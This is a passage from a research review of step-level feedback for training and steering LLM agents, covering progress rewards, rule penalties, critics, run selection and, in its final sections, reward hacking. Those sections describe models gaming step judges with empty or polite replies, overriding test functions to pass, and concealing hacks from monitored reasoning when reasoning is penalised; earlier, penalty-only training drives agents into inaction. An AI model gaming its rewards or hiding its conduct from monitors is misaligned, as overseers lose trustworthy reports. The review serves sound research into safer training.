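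Progress rewards worked better for mathematical proofs, where a program can count how many parts remain to be proved. With a 4B model, they cut the number of training rounds needed to reach 90% success from 7.0 to 4.4. The final success rate was the same, so the benefit was faster training. Li and Shi had earlier measured a 2.4-fold speed-up in a single run, but they found a slowdown when they repeated the experiment. Their published figures are averages of five runs.

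The formula measures how much the rewards in a group differ, but not whether they favour the right runs. Suppose two runs break a rule and succeed, while two follow it and fail. Var(O) and Var(Φ) are both 0.25, and the covariance is −0.25. With β = 2, Var(R) is 0.25 + 1 − 1 = 0.25, the same as with outcome rewards alone. But the two successful runs now score −1 and the two failures score 0, so training favours the failures. A developer who cares more about the rule than about success may want this.

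### Penalties for verifiable bad moves

Li and Shi recommend keeping the outcome reward and adding penalties for specific bad actions, because programs can often recognise mistakes more reliably than progress.

In this method, a rule checker examines every action. If the action breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to the text of that action, not the whole run. If the action fulfils an outstanding obligation, such as checking eligibility before a refund, it earns a small credit. The method normalises these step signals separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates the other.

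Li and Shi tested the penalties on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. The penalties covered destructive commands, such as deleting files or dropping a database. They trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward:

| Average result | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
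| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, and this wasn't because the agent did less. The difference in task success is well within the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 7.6 and 6.0 percentage points).

However, these agents failed about 90% of the tasks with either reward. An agent that rarely succeeds loses few successes by avoiding a destructive shortcut, so the result doesn't show how much the penalties would lower a more capable agent's success rate. Li and Shi also used simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service. On these tasks, agents trained with penalties kept a high success rate and broke almost no rules, while agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every run. But Li and Shi had chosen rules that didn't affect whether the agent could complete the task.

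### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

As with ToolSandbox's impossible tasks, an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Suppose skipping the eligibility check costs 0.5 and a correct refund earns 1:

| What the agent does | Penalty alone | Penalty and outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Checks eligibility and refunds correctly | 0 | 1 |
| Refunds correctly without the check | −0.5 | 0.5 |
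| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, an agent that does nothing scores as well as one that completes a perfect run. It also scores better on average than one that tries the task, because an agent that tries will sometimes forget the check.

Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". In one experiment, they trained a 30B model to write proofs and penalised every step that the proof checker rejected. With no other reward, the model's success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in one run but not in the other two. Even with an outcome reward, the penalty may be the only signal left if every attempt in a group fails, and it can then push the agent towards inaction.

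From these results, Li and Shi derive four design rules:

1. **Penalise specific actions that a program can verify.** Penalising a lack of progress encourages the agent to stop, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should affect how the agent does the task, not whether it tries.
3. **Reward the correct alternative.** In their tests, agents learned to follow the rules more slowly and less reliably without this credit.
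4. **Make sure the agent sometimes behaves correctly, and that it can't easily game the check.** Li and Shi add a few scripted examples of correct behaviour at the start of training.

The scripted examples matter because a reward can't reinforce something the agent never does. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but made no change. The agent never read the access file, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed. The agent learned the task after a single demonstration.

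Rules worked less well on τ-bench's airline tasks. Over 20 rounds of training, a 4B model's average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcome rewards, but only from 0.10 to 0.35 with added rules taken from the airline's policy. General rules, such as reading before writing, led to inaction. The hardest part of these tasks is working out which permitted change the customer wants, and a rule that specified this would in effect give the agent the answer. This comparison covers only the task reward, so it doesn't show whether the policy rules prevented violations that the outcome check misses.

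Li and Shi also let the model judge its own runs. It was better than the policy rules at predicting which runs had failed, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. But when they used its judgments as a reward, the agent's task reward fell to zero.

### Better recovery rather than better steps

Most of these methods assume that an agent improves by taking better individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* tests this assumption on agents that learned from outcome rewards alone. The researchers took situations from the middle of recorded runs and had Qwen3-4B choose the next step, 16 times before training and 16 times after.

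The researchers needed tasks where they could measure the quality of a step. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, receives test results and revises it, so they scored each version by the share of tests it passed. They also created situations in which the previous step was a mistake.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
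| Situations where the trained model chose better steps | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, straight after a mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a mistake, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a mistake, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model usually chose no better than the untrained one except after a mistake, and its advantage appeared mainly late in a run. On DeepCoder-MT, the average quality of its steps fell during training while its final results improved.

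An agent that relies on recovery needs enough turns to recover. With the full ten turns, the trained model solved 59.0% of the DeepCoder-MT tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. With the limit cut to a quarter of those turns, the trained model solved 29.2% and the untrained model 34.0%.

Outcome rewards explain this pattern because they are the same for a clean run as for one in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it. That is acceptable when the agent can revise its work, as with a draft program, but it is a problem when a step is irreversible, such as sending money to the wrong customer. Rewarding the quality of each step would address this directly, if someone could measure that quality.

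On FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move improved performance under tight turn limits. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, has no exact values, and two methods that work out credit for each step from the final result did no better there than GRPO under tight turn limits. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of each step, but it couldn't provide consistently good rewards across tasks.

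An accurate step score can still measure the wrong thing. Rewarding an agent at every turn for the share of tests passed would discourage it from writing a rough first program that fails most tests but reveals what the task requires. Averaging step scores could also favour an agent that makes five sound moves and gives up over one that makes a mistake, corrects it and finishes the job. Scoring each step by its effect on the chance of success avoids both problems, but that effect is hard to estimate.

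BudgetMix, the researchers' own proposal, rewards only the outcome and varies the turn limit during training from 10% to 100% of the usual number. The agent is told the limit, and a run that exceeds it gets no reward. On four benchmarks, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points over ordinary training when agents had a quarter of the usual turns, and it didn't reduce success at the full limit. It also largely prevented the decline in step quality.

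A tight turn limit makes careless mistakes more damaging, but it also encourages shortcuts such as skipping the eligibility check, so training would still need to penalize those shortcuts.

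## Using step feedback without reinforcement learning

Step feedback can also change an agent's results without serving as a reward. A second model can advise the agent while it works, or a program can use step scores to pick the best of several attempts. Developers can also use the scores to choose which runs a model learns to imitate, or to find what to repair. The first two uses need extra computation during the task, and an agent might also do better by using that computation to try again. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that the step feedback helped.

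### Advice during a run

Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, describe a critic for software agents, which works in four stages:

1. The critic reviews the run every few turns. It also does so when the agent makes no visible progress, repeats an action, gets an error, says it has finished or submits its work.
2. It either lets the agent continue or picks one problem. It then writes a note with the evidence, the smallest useful correction and a test for whether the problem is gone.
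3. A second check rejects notes that the evidence doesn't support or that repeat earlier advice.
4. The agent receives the note and carries on. The critic closes the note only when it has evidence that the correction worked, such as a passing test.

The last stage exists because an agent can follow advice without solving the problem. In one example, the agent adds the safeguard the critic asked for, but the required test still fails, so the note stays open.

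Mei and colleagues compared Opera with four earlier methods on three sets of programming tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B and the critic on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Feedback to the agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| SWE-PRM, on recent steps | 68.9% | 77.7% | 36.6% |
| SWE-Search, on the last action | 70.0% | 77.3% | 38.6% |
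| LLM-as-verifier, on the solution | 71.2% | 78.7% | 38.9% |
| Agentic Rubrics, on the solution | 71.9% | 78.3% | 39.5% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

Opera raised the success rate by 4.0 to 8.9 percentage points. SWE-PRM, which Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares recent steps with a list of common faults. After Mei and colleagues changed its timing to match Opera's, it raised the rate by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

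These results are only weak evidence that the feedback has to be about the steps. On every benchmark, both methods that judge the solution did slightly better than the two older methods that judge steps. Opera beats the better of the two solution-judging methods by only 0.6 to 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of Opera's own results.

The agent without a critic also had no comparable computation for, say, a second attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's greater ability may explain some of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because most agents improved even when the same model served as both agent and critic.

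Advice can't make up for missing ability. With a critic's advice, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it solved none of the DeepSWE tasks with or without the critic. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with an adviser called LivePlan. In nearly all the runs that apparently got worse with LivePlan's advice, the advice was right but the agent didn't follow it.

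The timing of advice matters too. In *Cadence* (2026), if the agent is making steady progress, a critic lets the next step go ahead and adds its advice afterwards. If the agent has gone wrong, the critic discards the proposed step and asks for a new one. Only discarding the step could prevent a wrong refund, because advice given afterwards doesn't reverse the payment.

### What a wrong alarm costs

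An interruption can also ruin a run that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a small critic that estimates the risk of failure at each step. When the estimated risk exceeds 60%, the system undoes the last action or adds a warning.

The critic predicted failure well. Given a step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it would rate the failed run's step as riskier about 94% of the time. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, its interruptions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B's rate fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, and GLM-4.7's by up to 4.

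To see why, let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a critic. Let r be the share of those failures that the interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a 50-task pilot in ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time without a critic. The critic turned about 12% of those failures into successes (r) and about 56% of the successes into failures (d), so the success rate changed by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or roughly +5 points. The critic helped because the agent had few successes to lose. With the same r and d, an agent that fails only 40% of its tasks would lose 29 points. The critic helps only if the agent's failure rate is above d / (r + d), which is 82% here. On all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points.

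The formula is true by definition, so using it on a pilot is the same as comparing success rates with and without the critic. The separate values of r and d are harder to interpret, because an agent's results vary from run to run even without a critic. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, a second run without a critic will turn about half of the failures into successes and half of the successes into failures. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* recommends repeated pairs of runs for this reason.

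Much of the apparent recovery in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments may be variation of this kind. They calculated that if the critic had interrupted only the HotPotQA runs that would otherwise have failed, Qwen-3-8B's success rate would have risen from 57.0% to 64.7%. An ordinary second attempt, with a perfect choice between the two, would have raised it to 68.0%. The second attempt also gave higher success rates for the other two models.

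They also interrupted Qwen-3-8B at random, as often as the critic did. Its success rate was 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the moments and 57% with no interruptions. The critic's information may therefore have added about two points, but the interruptions themselves lowered the rate by about eight. Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded straight away.

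Opera's critic, by contrast, explains what is wrong and how to test the correction. But explanations alone don't prevent the damage. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without intervention, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Programming agents may cope better with bad advice because they can run tests, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

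### Stopping a run early

Shi and colleagues' DynSTEER reviews a run to decide whether it should continue, and gives the agent no advice. It divides the run at its milestones. When the agent appears to reach one, DynSTEER scores the steps that led there on aspects such as progress, safety and use of tools. A simple program does the first review, and LLM judges take over where scores are low or uncertain. DynSTEER stops the run in any of three cases:

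- The agent attempts a forbidden action.
- The score for a stage falls below 0.4.
- The agent gets no closer to the next milestone over 16 observations in a row.

Shi and colleagues applied these rules to recordings of finished runs. Stopping would have saved 17.7% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on 39 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. This test can't show that the rules improve the success rate, because no agent received feedback or used the saved steps for another attempt.

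The reviews also offset much of the saving from the stops. On ToolSandbox, DynSTEER made 18 to 21 calls to an LLM judge for every 100 agent steps, and on SWE-bench Pro it made 7 to 10. A judge call may not cost the same as an agent step, but the net saving is probably much smaller than 17.7%.

A false alarm from step feedback can end a run that would have succeeded. In one ToolSandbox task, an agent had to set a reminder. It called an unsuitable tool, got errors, then found the right tool and finished the job. ToolSandbox gave the run full marks, but DynSTEER scored one stage at 0.27 and triggered a stop. Shi and colleagues present this as DynSTEER detecting a clumsy run, but a user who wanted the reminder would have wanted the run to continue.

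DynSTEER doesn't report how often its rules would stop a successful run. Forbidden actions caused 58% of the stops on ToolSandbox, and about 8% of the forbidden actions on the automatically generated lists had no match in the experts' lists. The study also doesn't compare its rules with a simple limit on the number of steps, which would need no judge.

### Choosing among several attempts

A scorer can instead wait until the agent has made several attempts and then choose one, as Lightman and colleagues' reward model did with maths solutions. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, found a way to do this without training a reward model. They use two versions of the same language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Each token in a run gets the score

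log(probability in the later version / probability in the earlier version)

If the later version gives a token a probability of 60% and the earlier one 20%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If training instead lowered the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is about −0.7. The idea is that reinforcement learning has already made useful choices more likely. Oh and colleagues call this score the "progress advantage" and prove that it is proportional to the advantage of the choice when training has fully optimised the model while penalising departures from the earlier version. Real models only approximate these conditions.

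One formula that worked well for scoring a whole run averages the token scores within each step and then takes the lowest step average, so a single bad step can rule out a run.

The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B on four benchmarks. All rows except the first use eight attempts per task:

| How the run was chosen | WebShop | τ²-bench airline | BFCL | AgentDojo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
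| One attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 21.0% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| At random | 26.4% | 64.8% | 38.5% | 89.0% | 54.7% |
| WildReward, one score for the whole run | 26.0% | 64.0% | 42.5% | 86.6% | 54.8% |
| Progress advantage | 42.0% | 72.0% | 42.5% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 49.0% | 78.0% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 67.5% |

Choosing at random uses the same eight attempts, so the 7.4-point difference comes from the scores, not extra attempts. A second model, Gemma4-4B, gained 5.7 points. Among the uses of step feedback during a task, this comparison most clearly separates the effect of the information in the feedback from the effect of more computation.

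The comparison with outcome feedback is weaker. WildReward didn't help, but its developers trained it on conversations between users and chatbots, so it may be unsuited to agents. Oh and colleagues also chose the best formula for each task, which favours their method, though they report that one fixed formula still beat the alternatives.

The extra attempts didn't always improve results. The single attempt in the first row matched progress advantage on BFCL and beat it on AgentDojo, with roughly an eighth of the compute.

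A wrong score can make the system choose a failed run over a good one, but it doesn't damage the good run. The attempts must not have lasting effects, though. A support agent that makes eight attempts at a refund, for example, must work on a copy of the database to avoid refunding the customer more than once. Scoring several proposed steps and carrying out only one would avoid this problem, but Oh and colleagues tested only complete runs.

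### Selecting runs to imitate

Developers often train agents by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded runs. They usually keep the runs that passed an outcome check, so the model also learns any detours and skipped checks in them. *AgentLens* describes the experiment needed to test whether choosing runs by their steps is better: train the same model on equal numbers of successful runs, chosen either by their steps or at random, then compare the results on new tasks.

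In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with coding agents. Their scoring program uses no language model. It checks, for example, whether the agent narrows its search to fewer files, whether each tool call matches what the agent has just said it will do, and whether the agent tries something different after an error. Two runs fixed the same bug, one in 36 steps and the other in 73 with many interrupted commands, and their scores differed by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

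From 38,382 suitable successful runs, they built training sets of 1,024 and trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on each:

| Training runs | Tasks solved, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Lowest structural scores | 21.8% |
| Highest structural scores | 27.6% |
| High structural scores, same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Best according to GPT-4o | 28.4% |

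All the training runs had passed their tests, so the random set shows what outcome feedback achieves alone. The sets had equal numbers of runs of similar length, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Scoring all 258,134 runs in the collection, including failures, would take about three hours on one processor core. Li and colleagues estimate that scoring only the 38,382 suitable runs with GPT-4o would cost $2,750.

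The 2.8-point gain over the random set is only 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Li and colleagues trained each model once. When they left out the measure of whether actions match intentions, the result fell to 23.0%, below the random set. That measure may be essential, or results may vary by several points from one training run to the next. They also report a larger gain on hard tasks, 6.7% against 2.2%, but that is three tasks against one.

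Rejecting a good run does little harm when thousands of others are available. A consistent bias in which runs are rejected matters more, because the model learns from the runs that remain. After an error, the model trained on high-scoring runs varied its next action less than the model trained on random ones, although the score rewards such variation. The score also doesn't measure whether a run followed the rules. A refund run that skips the eligibility check could score well because it is short and orderly.

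In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead used an LLM judge to score every turn for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and verification of results. They trained three models on either the 5,000 highest-scoring successful runs or 5,000 random successful runs. The largest model solved 86 of 229 test tasks at least once in three attempts when trained on the highest-scoring runs, and 67 when trained on the random ones.

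This overstates the benefit, because a test run passed only if the same kind of judge also approved its steps. The average task score, which leaves out that judgment, still rose from 0.55 to 0.64. But some training runs came from WildClawBench, which also supplied test tasks. If the selected set contained more of these runs than the random set, it would have had an advantage unrelated to the quality of the steps.

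A critic can also help produce the training data. Mei and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt programming tasks with Opera's advice, then trained it on the resulting runs. The model's success rate without a critic rose from 28.7% to 38.9% on SWE-Bench Pro tasks from projects it hadn't trained on. Training on runs by the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, which had served as the critic, gave nearly the same result, 39.5%. But training on the stronger model's runs lowered success on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%, while training on the advised runs raised it to 25.8%. They attribute the difference to the advised runs being made up of the smaller model's own actions. The experiment compared two sources of training runs, so it doesn't show whether advice on steps was better than advice on results.

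### From diagnosis to repair

Developers can also use Wu and colleagues' scores to decide where to look for a problem. In one failed run, the agent pursued the right goal and used its information well in the early turns, but its verification scores stayed low, and it delivered a result it hadn't checked. From the final score of 0 alone, a developer would have learned only that the run failed.

The separate scores are more useful for this purpose than their total. The score for a turn is

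goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

and a run needs an average of 0.6 to pass. An agent that scores 1 for goal alignment, 0.8 for efficiency, 0.8 for use of information and 0 for verification gets 0.64 and passes, even though Wu and colleagues found verification to be the main weakness across all the models.

A developer could respond by telling the agent to recheck its figures before replying. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, so their benchmark shows that step scores can locate weaknesses, but not that acting on the scores makes an agent more reliable. A fair test would give one developer the full trajectories of a set of failed runs and another developer only the final results of the same runs. Both would have equal time and computing to repair the agent, and the repaired agents would then attempt new tasks.

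A wrong diagnosis would waste the developer's time and leave the real fault in place. In one case, an agent cancelled a customer's whole order, and AgentRx identified a message that also contained a tool call as the cause. A developer who trusted that diagnosis would have enforced the message format, and the agent could still have cancelled the next customer's order.

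## When agents learn to satisfy the step checks

When a step check is used as a reward, training can teach the agent to exploit the check's flaws, whereas the same flaws only waste a developer's time if people just read the results. This is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to rewards that unintentionally allow shortcuts.

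Suppose a refund agent ends 1% of its runs too early, with a reply that sounds like a resolution, and an LLM judge always accepts this reply. This is plausible, since Mohammadi's judge missed seven of 13 real early stops. If the judge is right about all the other runs, it is 99% accurate. Suppose the agent then trains on the judge's verdicts. An early stop always earns the full reward, while an attempt at the refund sometimes fails, so early stops become more common. If each update doubles their odds, they make up 91% of runs after ten updates. The judge's accuracy has then fallen to 9%, although the judge itself hasn't changed.

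Adding more checks can help or hurt, depending on how their scores combine. If the checks act as a gate, the agent has to satisfy all of them, so each new check can block a shortcut. If the scores are summed, each new check also gives the agent another way to earn points, and it can collect them wherever that is easiest.

### Sums and minimums

Suppose a judge scores each step at the refund desk from 0 to 1:

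| Run | Score for each step | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct steps, including the refund | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Twelve plausible lookups and no refund | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| One polite reply and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum favours the twelve lookups, because every step adds to it. The minimum favours the correct run over the lookups, because an extra step can never raise it. But the polite reply has the highest minimum, because it has only one step that could score low.

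Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report both problems in *Stop Summation*, where they trained language models on maths questions. Their process reward model was trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is its return, the sum of the rewards from that step on.

Cheng and colleagues instead give every step up to and including the worst one a credit equal to the lowest reward in the solution. The earlier steps get the same credit as the worst one because they led to it. Later steps get 0 because they no longer affect the minimum.

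In practice, they use a smoother version that leaves the rest of the training code unchanged:

adjusted rᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T))

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i. When T is small, the worst step keeps almost all of its reward and the other rewards shrink to nearly 0, so the sum of all the rewards is close to the worst step's original reward.

In one solution from their training, the first three steps set out a plan and the other six carried it out, with several mistakes. Summing the rewards gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, but gave all six solution steps negative credits, including two that the reward model had scored highly. Training on these credits would make the model plan more and solve less. With the adjusted rewards, all nine steps got negative credits, and the first mistake got the most negative one.

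Summing the step rewards made training collapse after about 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged around 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training still collapsed when Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

The minimum worked much better. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taken from the best saved version of each model:

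| Reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, with the minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores with the minimum, and final answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The models trained with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the accuracy of the model trained on final answers. That figure doesn't include the computing needed to train and run the reward model.

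The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run with step scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply around update 270 while the step scores rose. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a high score to a harmless opening even if no solution follows. Every experiment that relied on step scores alone eventually failed.

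Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because an empty reply never matches the correct answer. The evidence that it also made the model more accurate is weaker. The combined version's lead in the table comes mostly from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. On two other models, the combined version led by 2 to 4 points.

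Final-answer checks can fail too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, another model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then withheld the reward from solutions that a program identified as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect.

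A different formula for comparing solutions penalised those with many steps, so the model wrote the whole solution as one very long step. An agent has less freedom to do this because each tool call marks a separate step. But it can still choose how many calls to make, so a summed score would give it a similar incentive to change that number.

### Visible progress and recorded progress

Progress rewards are harder to exploit if they depend on what has actually changed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, using 500 synthetic websites for activities such as shopping and banking.

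One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. In the first version of the website, the "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart in the database. A reward for visible changes would pay the agent for clicking it, even though the shop had no record of the item. Zhang and colleagues repaired the websites and turned each task into conditions that a program could verify. For the mouse, the program checks that:

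- the agent has visited the right product
- the price meets the limit
- the cart in the database contains the mouse
- the checkout form is valid
- the database lists the order as placed

Progress is the weighted share of conditions that the current state meets. The reward for a step is

(1 if the task is complete) + 0.5 × (change in progress) − (0.2 if the website rejects an update) − 0.01

If the five conditions have equal weight, an agent that meets the first four and stops earns 0.4 for progress, before the small deductions. An agent that also places the order earns 1.5. An agent that removes the mouse and adds it again gains nothing, because the progress it loses and regains cancels out. But an agent that stops early keeps the 0.4, which potential-based shaping would take back.

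Zhang and colleagues then compared three measures of progress on runs by partly trained agents. The first counted visible changes, such as clicks and edits to a form. The second was an LLM judge's estimate, based on the pages the agent had reached. The third used the verified conditions. They calculated how often high reported progress ended in failure:

high-progress failure rate = share of runs with progress above 0.8 that fail the task

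The rate was much lower for the verified conditions than for the other two measures. Counting visible changes gave high scores to many runs in which the agent clicked and typed without changing the right records. The LLM judge did better, but it still overestimated progress when a page looked right but the database behind it was wrong.

This is good evidence for checking states instead of appearances, although the verified conditions had a built-in advantage because they came from the same rule that defined success. The comparison shows where an agent could earn undeserved rewards, but finding out how readily it would learn to do so would require training separate agents on each measure.

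The training results support the use of verified progress more directly. Agents rewarded for verified progress completed 58.7% of tasks on new synthetic websites, compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded only at the end. On three outside benchmarks, the gains were 4 to 7 percentage points. Dense rewards helped here much as the comparison with reinforcement learning predicts, and they took little computation because they could be checked with database queries.

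They helped less on the unrepaired websites, where only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. A state check is unreliable when the database is faulty, and even with a sound database it can't detect a skipped eligibility check unless the system records those checks.

### Partial credit for passing tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether finer rewards also leave less room for cheating. They used programming problems with a loophole. The model could define its own version of the function that ran the tests and so pass without solving the problem.

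In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained with either a sparse reward, given only for programs that passed every test, or a dense reward, proportional to the number of tests passed. Reward hacking took hold slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The final extent of hacking was almost the same, and the model trained on the dense reward solved slightly more problems.

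Wong and colleagues explain the small delay by the way GRPO compares attempts. Suppose the model tries a problem four times. One attempt replaces the tests and gets full marks, while the others pass 80%, 50% and 10% of them:

| Reward | Rewards for the four attempts | Advantage of the attempt that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 |
| In proportion to tests passed | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.18 |

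Partial credit raises the average reward, so the cheating attempt stands out less. Training still reinforces it because it has the highest reward. With partial credit, the model discovered the loophole at least as early, but cheating took longer to spread.

Partial credit also led the model to write longer and longer answers in two training runs, one with the loophole and one without, until every answer reached the length limit. Wong and colleagues think this happened because some partly correct programs received a larger penalty than the long, useless answers.

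The comparison has limited relevance to process checks, because both rewards depend on tests of the finished program. Partial credit makes the outcome check more detailed, but it doesn't cover the step where the model replaces the tests.

### Actions and stated reasoning

A trajectory contains tool calls, which have effects outside the model, and often written reasoning, which may not. If an agent is penalized for a tool call, such as issuing a refund without a successful eligibility check, it can avoid the penalty by checking eligibility. But if it is penalized for its written reasoning, such as "I'll skip the eligibility check", it can leave out that sentence and still skip the check.

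Google encountered this problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

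| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Mentions of reward hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was hacking far less. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the rise in hacking, since models can learn to hack more without such a penalty. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained informative but was less dependable.

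Dragan and Popa cite this result as one reason Google doesn't penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning. The same concern applies when an LLM judge reads a whole trajectory and its verdict is used as a reward. The judge may mark down a run because the agent openly describes a shortcut, but pass a run in which the agent takes the same shortcut silently. A developer can reduce the pressure on the agent to hide shortcuts by showing the judge only the tool calls, results and messages to the customer, and keeping the reasoning for people who monitor the agent.

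Some automatic scores have a similar weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues chose training runs using a program that checks whether each tool call matches what the agent has just said it will do. This check is reasonable for choosing among existing runs, but if it were used as a reward, the agent could learn to change its descriptions instead of its actions.

An agent can also game a check on its actions. For example, it can check eligibility for a different order from the one it refunds, unless the rule requires a successful result for the same order and amount.

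### Checks outside the training loop

A developer can detect reward hacking more easily with a check that plays no part in training. In Cheng and colleagues' run with step scores alone, a program recorded whether each final answer was correct, but the result didn't affect the reward. Without this record, the rising step scores around update 270 would have looked like progress.

Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they repaired their websites. The program that decided whether a task could be completed also guided the repairs, so a repair might have satisfied the program without fixing the website. They therefore wrote a second program and replayed 240 tasks by hand:

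| Method | Tasks that could be completed, original websites | Tasks that could be completed, repaired websites |
|---|---|---|
| Program that guided the repairs | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Separate program | 46.1% | 92.9% |
| Replay by the researchers | 44.8% | 91.7% |

The first program gave slightly too much credit, but the excess was no larger after the repairs than before, so the repairs don't seem to have exploited it. An agent trained with reinforcement learning would be more likely to exploit a check's flaws than these repairs were, because it makes far more attempts and learns directly from the scores.

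If the only check for a rule is kept out of training, the agent has no incentive to follow that rule. It's safer to have two independent checks for the same fault, one used in training and one kept out of it. At the refund desk, a program could reward the agent for obtaining an eligibility result, while people review a sample of runs to see whether the agent used the result properly.

Developers also need to test a judge again on runs by the trained agent. Cheng and colleagues' reward model did well in tests before they used it for training. It scored 57.5 on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, above the previous best of 56.5. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy rose from 42.4% for a single attempt to 62.6%. But the model later gave high scores to "Thank you". In Li and Shi's experiments, the model that judged its own runs also predicted failures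 fairly well but did not work as a reward.

These results show that a judge's accuracy on earlier runs poorly predicts how well it will work as a reward. They don't show that further testing and retraining would solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues recommend updating the reward model as the language model changes, but leave this to future work.

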